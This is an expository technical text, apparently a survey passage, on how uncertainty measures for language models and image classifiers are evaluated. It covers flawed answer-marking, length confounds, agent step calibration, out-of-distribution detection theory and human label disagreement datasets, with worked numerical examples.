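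Chen and colleagues compared which questions were most uncertain under different measures, using Qwen2.5-32B and QASC, a set of science questions. Two of the measures were semantic entropy and P(True), which is based on the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. They took the most uncertain tenth of questions under each of these two measures, and the overlap divided by the union was 0.08. The two groups shared about 15 percent of their members, compared with 10 percent for two random tenths. With so little overlap, marking one answer wrongly can make one measure look better and another look worse.

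A researcher can exploit this freedom to make a measure look better. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, counted how often each of 14 measures ranked in the top three on question-answering data, first using an average over several judges and then using whichever correctness function suited the measure best. Perplexity, which reflects how improbable the answer's tokens (words or word pieces) are on average, ranked in the top three 12.5 percent of the time with the average and 44 percent with the most favorable function. Answer length, a crude baseline, rose from 31 to 56 percent.

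### Errors unrelated to the score

Some judging errors do little harm to a comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers marked wrong that are truly wrong, and $\beta$ the share of answers marked right that are truly wrong. Suppose that the judge's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, both among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones.

AUROC compares one answer marked wrong with one marked right. Both marks are accurate with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$, and the score then orders the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC implies. Both are inaccurate with probability $\alpha\beta$, which reverses the comparison. Otherwise the two answers are really of the same kind, and the score succeeds half the time. Adding the cases gives

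$$\text{measured} - 0.5 = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(\text{true} - 0.5).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive an equivalent expression and note that the factor is the same for every measure. The ranking of measures by AUROC therefore stays the same in expectation as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. Under the same assumption, every selective risk for a given model changes by one linear rule, so the ranking by AURC also stays the same.

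Ielanskyi and colleagues use the factor $1-2p$ for marks that flip at random with probability $p$. This factor is exact when half of the answers are right. If 90 percent are right and 10 percent of all marks flip, half of the answers marked wrong are right, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. About 1 percent of the answers marked right are wrong, so $\beta$ is about 0.01. The correct factor is then about 0.49, while $1-2p$ gives 0.8.

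Even unrelated errors can change the ranking in a finite test set. With a factor of 0.7, a true gap of 0.03 between two measures shrinks to 0.021, while the sampling error does not shrink. All the measures also face the same set of wrong marks, which by chance will lower some scores more than others. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measure's estimated performance could reach 0.04. Averaging the results from four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten reduced it little further, but averaging does not remove a mistake that all the judges make.

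Chen and colleagues propose a stricter metric, the share of errors a measure flags while also flagging fewer than 0.1 percent of right answers. This metric requires nearly perfect labels of which answers are right. Suppose 1 percent of the answers marked right are actually wrong. A perfect measure gives those answers high uncertainty too, and each one it flags counts as a false alarm. If they are spread evenly among the true errors when ranked by uncertainty, the measure reaches the 0.1 percent limit after flagging only a tenth of the true errors.

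### Errors that follow length

The ranking of two measures can reverse when the judge's errors depend on something that also affects the score. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 60 of each are correct. A word-overlap rule marks 48 of the correct long answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. One measure has a true AUROC of 0.80 and does not depend on length. The other is the answer's length, which is unrelated to correctness in this example.

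| Measure | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Informative measure | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Length wins because 88 of the 128 answers marked wrong are long, compared with 12 of the 72 marked right.

Several uncertainty measures depend on length. A model's probability for an answer is a product of token probabilities, so each extra token tends to lower it. ROUGE-L's F1 score, which measures word overlap, also falls as an answer gets wordier. Santilli and colleagues tested eight measures under seven correctness functions, using four 7-billion-parameter models and four sets of factual questions. Length baselines were competitive with uncertainty measures when answers were marked by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when judge models did the marking.

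Four human raters also assessed each of 450 answers, and the judge models' verdicts matched theirs most closely. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend judge models, but warn against using the same model both to judge answers and to compute the uncertainty score. A model that wrongly names Mahler as the composer of *The Planets* may give that answer a low uncertainty score and also mark it correct.

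Ilia and Aziz found that automatic marking distorted results even when it was fairly accurate. They collected human marks for four models' answers to questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, and compared seven uncertainty measures under human and automatic marks. The best measures usually lost the most AUROC under automatic marks. For Llama-8B on TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human marks and 0.81 on average under the more accurate automatic functions. Marking errors unrelated to the measures could explain much of this pattern, because they shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. A factor of 0.74 lowers 0.92 to 0.81 but lowers 0.60 by only 0.03.

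They cannot explain the results for Qwen-7B on the same dataset. Under human marks, the entropy of its sampled answers ranked last of seven measures, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the least accurate functions, its AUROC averaged 0.96 and it ranked near the top, while the measure that ranked best under human marks fell to about sixth place. Each comparison used only 100 answers, but a change this large is hard to attribute to chance.

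Correctness functions with nearly the same accuracy also produced quite different rankings of the measures. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking on a small human-marked sample whether a judge reproduces the human ranking, rather than relying only on its accuracy at marking answers.

Tasks where correctness is known don't need a judge. Liu and colleagues take multiple-choice questions and compute a model's confidence in each option as if the model had written it. The labels are reliable, but the wrong options may not resemble the mistakes the model would make itself. Ielanskyi and colleagues use programming problems and check each answer by running unit tests on it. A program can pass its tests and still contain a bug, but its wording doesn't affect the mark. They also found that the best measure varied between tasks, so a ranking from code may not hold for factual questions.

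### Wrong labels in image test sets

The same arithmetic applies to classifiers whose test labels contain mistakes. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98 percent of 10,000 images, and 1 percent of the labels are wrong at random. The test then counts about 298 errors, of which 98 are correct predictions with wrong labels. That makes $\alpha$ about one third and $\beta$ almost zero, so a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.80. A given number of wrong labels lowers the measured AUROC more when the model is more accurate.

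Random labelling errors leave the expected ranking of the measures unchanged, but wrong labels may be concentrated on blurred or unusual images. If the model classifies a blurred image correctly but the label is wrong, a score that rises with blur is credited with detecting an error the model didn't make. If the mislabelled image is clear, a good measure is penalised for giving it low uncertainty. AURC penalises such cases most heavily, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Traub and colleagues.

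Rechecking labels takes little work when the model is accurate. In the example, people would need to inspect only the 298 recorded errors to remove nearly all the damage. This would not find mistakes that the training and test labels share, because the model may have learned them, and its predictions would then count as correct.

### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have more than one right answer. If you ask a model to name a moon of Jupiter and it divides its probability among Io, Europa and Ganymede, its semantic entropy is high, but it will be right whichever it names. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that current uncertainty measures work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to random on ambiguous ones.

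Entropy alone cannot show whether a model's uncertainty reflects Bayes risk or regret. When a question has a single right answer, the Bayes risk is zero, so any spread in the model's predictions comes from imperfect knowledge. When there are two equally probable right answers, a model that gives each a probability of one half has one bit of entropy and no regret. A model that splits its probability equally between the only right answer and a wrong one also has one bit of entropy, but its log-loss regret is one bit.

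Tomov and colleagues built two question sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, that come with estimated true answer distributions. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which uses MAQA*, explains that the estimates come from how often each valid answer appears together with the question's keywords in large text collections. These counts reflect how often people mention an answer, not whether it is right. If a question asks for a moon of Jupiter, a little-known moon is as good an answer as Europa, but a model that named it often would have a large regret when scored against these estimates.

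The size of the drop in AUROC also depends on the kind of question. The original *MAQA* (2024) reported a much larger drop, relative to single-answer questions, on questions that ask for several answers than on AmbigQA questions, most of which call for one answer but have ambiguous wording.

### Naming what counts as an error

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) propose in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that evaluators always state the target, the criterion for deciding whether an answer meets it, and the metric. They distinguish four uses of uncertainty. A model might abstain because its answer may be incorrect, revise an answer that may not be faithful to the supplied documents, ask for clarification when a question is underspecified, or review doubtful reasoning.

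Correctness and grounding can require opposite marks for the same answer. Suppose a document gives the wrong year for a merger, and a model asked to summarise it gives the right year from memory. The answer is correct but not grounded in the document, so a measure that gives it low uncertainty succeeds in a test of correctness and fails in a test of grounding.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks with three models. One task tested grounding, using human annotations of unsupported passages. The others tested short factual answers, long factual texts, and whether a model declines to answer questions about things that do not exist. The link between uncertainty and error was often weak, and the ranking of the measures changed substantially between tasks and models.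 Several measures stayed near the bottom throughout, so the results are more useful for ruling measures out than for choosing the best one overall.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching for documents and running programs. The record can then show whether each step was right or whether the whole run succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence in the steps does not guarantee accurate confidence in the run.

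Suppose an agent must complete ten steps to finish a task, succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and reports a confidence of 0.9 at every step. If the errors are independent, the run succeeds 35 percent of the time. If all ten steps always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The agent's confidence in its steps is equally accurate in both cases. Lin and colleagues found that step errors were linked in traces from four models, with runs of up to 50 steps.

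They propose measuring the gap between confidence and observed success at several checkpoints during a run. Pooling the checkpoints can hide overconfidence at some of them. If an agent always reports 90 percent confidence, and its success rate is 95 percent at each of six early checkpoints and 60 percent at one late checkpoint, its average success rate is 90 percent. The agent appears perfectly calibrated although it is badly overconfident late in the run. Lin and colleagues saw late overconfidence of this kind disappear when they pooled their data.

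The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Step number can distort a test of agents much as length distorts a test of single answers. If long runs fail more often, any score that rises with the step number will have a good AUROC on checkpoints pooled across steps, even if it cannot tell a failing run from a successful one at the same step. Comparing runs only at the same step removes that advantage.

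## Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether a measure of uncertainty is higher for inputs from a different distribution than the training data. The experimenter knows where each input came from, so the test doesn't require deciding which answers are right.

### How the test works

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes the usual procedure. An experimenter trains a model on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The experimenter then computes the uncertainty measure for held-out images from that dataset and for images from a different one, such as the house numbers of SVHN. AUROC here is the probability that a random image from the second dataset gets a higher value than a random held-out image from the first.

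Many papers also report a false positive rate. Some count familiar inputs as positive and report the share of foreign inputs that the model accepts when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. A random score would accept 95 percent of both. Other papers count foreign inputs as positive and set the threshold to catch 95 percent of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that these are different metrics with the same name. The threshold in the second version changes with each foreign dataset, but a deployed model needs a single threshold for all inputs.

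Foreign inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Under a semantic shift, they belong to new classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane. Under a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for instance from photographs to cartoons. Researchers also call a foreign set near or far depending on how closely it resembles the training data. Paplhám and colleagues use CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from other classes, as the near set for CIFAR-10.

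The choice of foreign set matters more for some measures than for others. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods on near and far sets, and the two rankings correlated at 0.92 for CIFAR-10 and 0.74 for photographs of faces. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found much less consistency among scores designed for detection. One of them, ViM, combines a network's raw class scores with a check for unusual internal features. Compared with a simple baseline, the highest predicted probability, ViM had a false positive rate more than 50 points lower on images of random noise, but more than 20 points higher on a near set and on photographs of plants and animals. Xia and Bouganis also dropped several foreign datasets because they found familiar classes in them.

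### Why unfamiliar inputs should be uncertain

Out-of-distribution detection is used as a test because epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be higher on inputs unlike the training data. The test also has a practical justification under semantic shifts, where inputs belong to none of the model's classes. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, has no correct answer for an aeroplane, so it should always abstain.

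This second reason doesn't apply to covariate shifts. A cartoon cat is still a cat, and a model that would label it correctly gives up a correct answer by abstaining. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that engineers build networks to give the same prediction when an object moves or the lighting changes. If a network does so, its predictions can't be used to detect the change.

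Even for new classes, the argument supports a high conditional risk more clearly than a high regret. Under zero-one loss, "cat" and "dog" are both wrong for the aeroplane, so the conditional risk is 1. Someone who knew everything about the photograph but had to choose one of those answers would also be wrong, so the Bayes risk is 1 and the regret is 0. If "neither" were allowed, the Bayes risk would be 0 and the regret of answering "cat" or "dog" would be 1. Whether a perfect measure of regret should flag the aeroplane therefore depends on which answers the experimenter allows.

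### The optimal detector

Let $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ the density of foreign ones. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives foreign inputs from a general photo collection, which includes some pets:

| Kind of photograph | Share of familiar inputs | Share of foreign inputs | $p_{\text{ood}}/p_{\text{id}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat or dog | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
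| Blurred cat or dog | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Wolf-like animal | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Aeroplane | 0 | 0.60 | infinite |

A detector that may flag at most 4 percent of familiar inputs can flag every aeroplane without using any of that allowance. If it also flags wolf-like animals until it reaches the limit, it catches 84 percent of the foreign inputs, compared with only 62 percent if it reaches the limit by flagging a quarter of the blurred pets instead.

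The same reasoning works for any two densities. If a detector flags some inputs with a low ratio and passes others with a higher one, it can exchange groups that contain equal shares of the familiar inputs. The false alarms stay the same and the number of foreign inputs caught goes up. No such exchange remains once the detector flags inputs in order of

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

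This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Paplhám and colleagues apply to the OOD test. The likelihood ratio detects the largest share of foreign inputs at every false-alarm rate, so it has the highest possible AUROC, which is 0.94 in the example. A score that is highest for blurred pets, lower for wolf-like animals, and lowest for both clear pets and aeroplanes has an AUROC of 0.54, although it might predict well which pets the model will mislabel.

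The ratio doesn't depend on labels or a loss. If the task changed from telling cats from dogs to telling indoor from outdoor scenes, the conditional risk, Bayes risk and regret of each photograph could all change, but the ratio would stay the same. If the foreign images came from a collection of X-rays instead of the general photo collection, the ratio would change for every kind of photograph, but the model's risk on each one would not. Measures therefore score better on the OOD test for tracking a quantity that depends partly on the experimenter's source of foreign images.

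More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they don't shrink the ratio. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, the learner has no uncertainty left about its parameters and therefore no epistemic uncertainty, but foreign inputs still exist. They also trained a Bayesian final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. With more training examples, the layer's uncertainty about its parameters shrank and its detection of foreign inputs got worse.

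The argument holds only if enough familiar data would determine the model's predictions everywhere. This is true of a layer with a fixed number of parameters, but a more flexible learner can remain uncertain in regions without data, since it may learn nothing about aeroplanes from a million pictures of pets. Its uncertainty there would still not equal the likelihood ratio, because it has no information about which unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

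### Ambiguous pets and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors fail because they measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution. A score based on predicted probabilities measures how unsure the model is about which known class to choose. It therefore flags familiar inputs that are ambiguous and misses unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies confidently.

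Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label may be correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. The AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6, because the model was also uncertain about the familiar images. To show that a model can also be confident about unfamiliar images, they trained a small network on cars and trucks and tested it on dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, with confidences that almost entirely overlapped those for real trucks.

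The problem persists in larger models. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on or adapted to ImageNet against three out-of-distribution datasets. At thresholds that accepted 95 percent of in-distribution images, the highest predicted probability also accepted 66.5 percent of out-of-distribution images on average. Entropy and two measures based on raw class scores each accepted more than 60 percent.

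One of their language experiments is weaker evidence of failure. They took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. It accepted at least 95 percent of the SNLI examples, no better than a random score. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have answered the accepted examples correctly, and accepting them is an error only by the OOD test's definition.

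### What the features contain

Other detectors use a network's features, the internal values from which it computes its class scores. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's features are from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for the usual spread in each direction. It can work only if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have different features, and training doesn't encourage the network to learn differences that don't help distinguish the known classes.

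Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have.

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features can distinguish familiar images from foreign ones. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier for each foreign dataset on the features of both familiar and foreign images. Practical detectors have no foreign examples to learn from, but even with this advantage, the classifier could not cleanly separate held-out images on difficult foreign sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear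 classifier might detect differences that a linear one misses. Still, a practical detector is unlikely to do better without foreign examples.

A second oracle kept all the features but selected the directions used in the Mahalanobis distance. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, which shows that many of the directions in the ordinary distance were irrelevant to the task. For one vision transformer, the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. This is expected from the likelihood ratio, because the best score depends on the foreign source.

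Larger models with broader training do better. On ImageNet-OOD, detection by highest predicted probability missed 83 percent of foreign images with a ResNet-18 and 56 percent with a far larger transformer trained on internet-scale data. The linear oracle still had an error of more than 5 percent with the transformer's features. Li and colleagues also found a sharp jump in AUROC for models whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so these images were not foreign to them. The same may be true of any model whose training data are too large or too secret to check.

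In one study, training a model to be uncertain on a chosen set of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A developer who selected models by the out-of-distribution test alone could therefore choose one that handles ordinary variation worse.

### Far from the training data

An earlier paper, *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021), explains why uncertainty may stop changing with distance. It studies classifiers that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes its raw class scores by a linear formula in each. If one feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region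 it never leaves. The raw scores then grow without limit at constant rates, and the predicted probabilities settle at fixed values, with one class getting all the probability unless two classes share the same rate.

The theorem covers four measures: the highest predicted probability, the entropy of the average prediction, the variance between ensemble members, and mutual information. Each approaches a fixed value as one feature grows and the input moves far from the data. The theorem assumes that this feature affects every class score in the final region of every network. This assumption fails, for example, along a decision boundary parallel to the feature's axis.

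The fixed value can be high. Suppose three networks predict one of two classes, and each becomes certain far from the data. Mutual information falls to zero if they all choose the same class, but settles at 0.92 bits if one disagrees, and that may be higher than for any familiar input. Ulmer and Cinà found in simulations that an ensemble trained to have diverse members avoided the large regions of constant uncertainty seen with other methods. Under the theorem, then, whether an ensemble detects distant inputs depends on how its members happen to extrapolate. The theorem also applies more naturally to medical measurements than to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

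Ulmer and Cinà mention distance-aware models as a possible remedy. These tie the uncertainty of a prediction to the distance between the input and the training data, so confidence doesn't simply carry over into regions without data. This addresses the problem in the theorem and fits the idea that a model should be less certain where it has no training data. Distance awareness can help with the overlapping features of cats and dogs only if the network's measure of distance separates them.

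Distance also supplies at most half of the likelihood ratio. A perfect measure of distance might tell us how rare an input is among familiar ones, which is $p_{\text{id}}$, but not how common it is among foreign ones. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio is

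$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} = e^{2x-2}.$$

An input at $x = -3$ is very rare in the training data, but the ratio there is only 0.0003 because such an input is even rarer among foreign inputs. A score that flags both tails using the true density $p_{\text{id}}$ has an AUROC of 0.86 in this test, compared with 0.92 for the ratio. Flagging both tails is still the more sensible policy for someone who has no idea which foreign inputs will arrive.

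### Disagreement below the top label

The choice of uncertainty measure also affects the result when the networks stay the same. Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed epistemic uncertainty from ensembles of five. They used the versions of mutual information that correspond to log, Brier and zero-one loss. They also approximated the second-order distribution with Monte Carlo dropout and with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained parameters. These are the mean AUROCs over three runs:

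| Foreign data | Method | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

For ensembles on SVHN, the standard deviations are between 0.005 and 0.007, so the difference between log and Brier loss in that row is small enough to be chance, but the zero-one version falls too far below both for that to be chance.

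The zero-one measure is zero whenever all the networks have the same most probable class, no matter how much their probabilities differ. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, mutual information is 0.11 bits and the Brier version is 0.05, but the zero-one version is zero. Many familiar and foreign inputs therefore tie at zero. If 95 percent of familiar inputs and 60 percent of foreign ones score zero, the AUROC can't exceed 0.685, however well the measure ranks the rest.

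Under zero-one loss, though, a value of zero is correct given the learner's beliefs. If every plausible model predicts "cat", learning which model is right would not change the prediction, so the expected regret is zero. The measure satisfies its definition but still performs badly at OOD detection. The earlier proof about matching losses showed that a selector for zero-one loss shouldn't use the log version merely because it detects OOD images better.

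Hofman and colleagues suggest that the log version does best because log loss penalises overconfident predictions, whereas zero-one loss ignores confidence. This fits the results on CIFAR-10 but not all the results on other datasets. With ImageNet or photographs of food as the familiar data, the log version won all 14 comparisons, but the zero-one version beat the Brier version in 10 of them, even though Brier loss takes confidence into account. They also warn that AUROC reflects both the properties of a measure and the kind of shift in the test.

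### Rejecting errors and foreign inputs together

Xia and Bouganis argue that the purpose of detecting foreign inputs is to avoid acting on bad predictions. Rejecting a familiar input does no harm if the model would have misclassified it. A selector should therefore separate correct predictions on familiar inputs from errors on familiar inputs and from all foreign inputs.

The standard OOD test conflicts with the aim of detecting errors because it treats every familiar input as one to accept, even if the model misclassifies it. Suppose a model misclassifies 19 percent of familiar inputs, and a score separates foreign inputs from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.91. If the score has the same distribution on errors as on foreign inputs, its overall AUROC is 0.81 × 0.91 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.83. If it has the same distribution on errors as on correct predictions, its AUROC is 0.91, so it does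 better on the test even though it can't detect errors.

Xia and Bouganis observed a similar trade-off in a ResNet-50 with an error rate of 19 percent on 200 ImageNet classes. They measured how well several scores separated the model's correct predictions from its errors and from out-of-distribution inputs, with the second result averaged over nine datasets. The energy score in the table is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw class scores.

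| Score | AUROC (%), foreign inputs against correct predictions | AUROC (%), errors against correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Energy | 92.1 | 82.1 |
| ViM | 92.3 | 80.6 |

The energy score is one point better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but eight points worse at detecting errors. Xia and Bouganis propose keeping a score based on predicted probabilities and lowering the confidence mainly when the features are unusual according to a second score. This improved detection of most out-of-distribution datasets and reduced the AUROC for detecting errors by less than 0.2 points.

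Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best selector for the joint task. It must accept at least a share $t$ of familiar inputs. Its cost is $(1-\alpha)$ times the selective risk on those inputs plus $\alpha$ times the share of foreign inputs it accepts. Let $r(x)$ be the conditional risk at $x$ if the input is familiar, and $g(x)$ the likelihood ratio. If the selector accepts exactly the share $t$, accepting $x$ adds

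$$p_{\text{id}}(x)\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{t}\,r(x) + \alpha\, g(x)\right]$$

to the cost. The factor in front is the amount that $x$ contributes towards the required share, so the selector should accept inputs with the smallest bracket first. Multiplying the bracket by $t/(1-\alpha)$ gives the optimal score:

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha t}{1-\alpha}\, g(x).$$

This score does depend on the loss, through $r$. In the earlier example, suppose the model errs on 40 percent of blurred pets and 10 percent of familiar wolf-like animals, and $t$ is 0.9. If accepted foreign inputs and errors have equal weight ($\alpha = 0.5$), blurred pets score 0.85 and wolf-like animals score 5.5, so the selector rejects wolf-like animals first. If accepted foreign inputs have little weight ($\alpha = 0.05$), the scores are 0.42 and 0.38, and it rejects blurred pets first.

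Franc and colleagues tested the formula on ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.5$. They estimated the likelihood ratio by training a classifier on part of each foreign dataset and measured the area under the curve of joint cost, in percent, where lower is better:

| Score | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 17.5 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Likelihood ratio alone | 14.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
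| Optimal combination | 6.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The combination beats either component by a wide margin, but it used examples of the foreign data. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can reliably come close to the best selector for every foreign source. Familiar data are compatible with any foreign distribution, so they can't determine $g$. When Franc and colleagues replaced the estimated ratio with existing detection scores, the best combination they list for SSB-Hard had a cost of 17.0. Using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and foreign inputs, such as a record of what a deployed model receives, reduced the cost to 6.4.

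The joint task is the better test for someone deploying a model, because it doesn't penalise a selector for rejecting inputs the model gets wrong. But it still doesn't test epistemic uncertainty alone. Its optimal score adds the conditional risk, which includes label noise, to a ratio of input densities. A measure computed only from predicted label distributions contains no direct information about that ratio.

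## Human label disagreement

Rejection tests and out-of-distribution detection do not use the true label distribution $p$. When many people label the same input, the fraction who choose each label directly estimates $p$. Researchers use these fractions, called the annotator distribution, to test uncertainty measures in two ways.

### Disagreement as a target and as a stand-in

If aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels, an aleatoric measure should be higher where people disagree more. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) used the entropy of the annotators' labels for each image in a relabelled version of ImageNet as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and computed its rank correlation with the scores of 18 uncertainty methods. Almost all the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46.

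Those values are hard to judge because images with unanimous labels all tie at zero entropy, so a score without ties cannot reach a Spearman correlation of 1. If a share $t$ of the images tie at zero and the rest all differ, the highest possible correlation is $\sqrt{1-t^3}$. This limit is 0.70 when 80 percent of images tie and 0.52 when 90 percent do, so a correlation of 0.45 could be mediocre or close to the limit, depending on how many images tie.

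The annotator distribution can also replace $p$ in the formulas for conditional risk $T$, Bayes risk $A$ and regret $E$, as Paplhám and colleagues do. They include numerical labels, using guesses of a person's age from a photograph. Suppose five people guess 30, 31, 33, 35 and 41. The median guess, 33, has the smallest mean error, 3.0 years, which is the Bayes risk under absolute loss. A model that predicts 35 has a mean error of 3.4 years, so its regret is 0.4 years.

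Using disagreement as a target requires only that its entropy rank the inputs correctly, but computing the regret requires the shares themselves to be accurate, because any error in them changes the measured distance between the model's prediction and $p$.

### Who labelled what

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues created CIFAR-10H by paying 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort the CIFAR-10 test images into ten classes. Each worker labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 workers who got fewer than 75 percent of these right. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, since people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects.

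Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, assembled the DCIC suite, ten image datasets with several labels per image. CIFAR-10H is one of them. The others differ widely in who did the labelling and how often:

| Dataset | Task | Images | Mean labels per image | Mean agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Animals and vehicles | 10,000 | 51 | 95% |
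| Plankton | Species groups, labelled by citizen scientists | 12,280 | 24 | 93% |
| Benthic | Seafloor plants and animals | 4,867 | 4.5 | 83% |
| QualityMRI | Quality of scans, rated by radiologists | 310 | 100 | 72% |
| Pig | Tail injuries, labelled by workers with domain knowledge | 10,237 | 7 | 65% |

For text, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For most items, workers read a context and a statement and decided whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers first had to pass a test of five easy items, which about 40 percent failed. One in ten later items had a known answer, and the system blocked workers who missed too many of these. From two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items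 on which only three of the five original labellers had agreed, so disagreement in ChaosNLI is much higher than in ordinary text of this kind.

The age guesses come from APPA-REAL, which has several guesses for each of 7,591 faces. People guessed apparent age, so a regret of zero on this dataset means that a model predicts the typical guess well, even though that guess may be quite different from the person's real age.

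### Calibration to the majority label

Many evaluations reduce people's votes to a majority label before comparing them with a model. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this makes a model look miscalibrated even when its probabilities match the votes exactly. The paper examined expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose that, on each of 100 items, 60 percent of people choose the same answer and a model gives that answer a probability of 0.6. The model's top answer always matches the majority label, so its calibration error is 0.4, the gap between its accuracy of 1 and its confidence of 0.6.

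On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, predictions equal to the annotator distribution had a calibration error of 0.25. The language model RoBERTa had an error of only 0.14, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.03. Baan and colleagues instead propose comparing each prediction with the annotators' votes on the same item, for example by total variation distance. By that measure, temperature scaling helped much less, reducing the mean distance from 0.26 to 0.22. It removed some of the worst mismatches but also reduced the number of near-exact matches.

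The paper's title claims more than its argument supports. A user may only want to know how often a model will agree with the majority vote, for instance if a panel decides each case by majority. For that user, a confidence of 0.6 on the 100 items really is too low. When a question has a checkable answer, the probability of being correct is a third quantity. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) points out that a vote share of 0.8 is calibrated only if the majority is right on 80 percent of the questions with that share.

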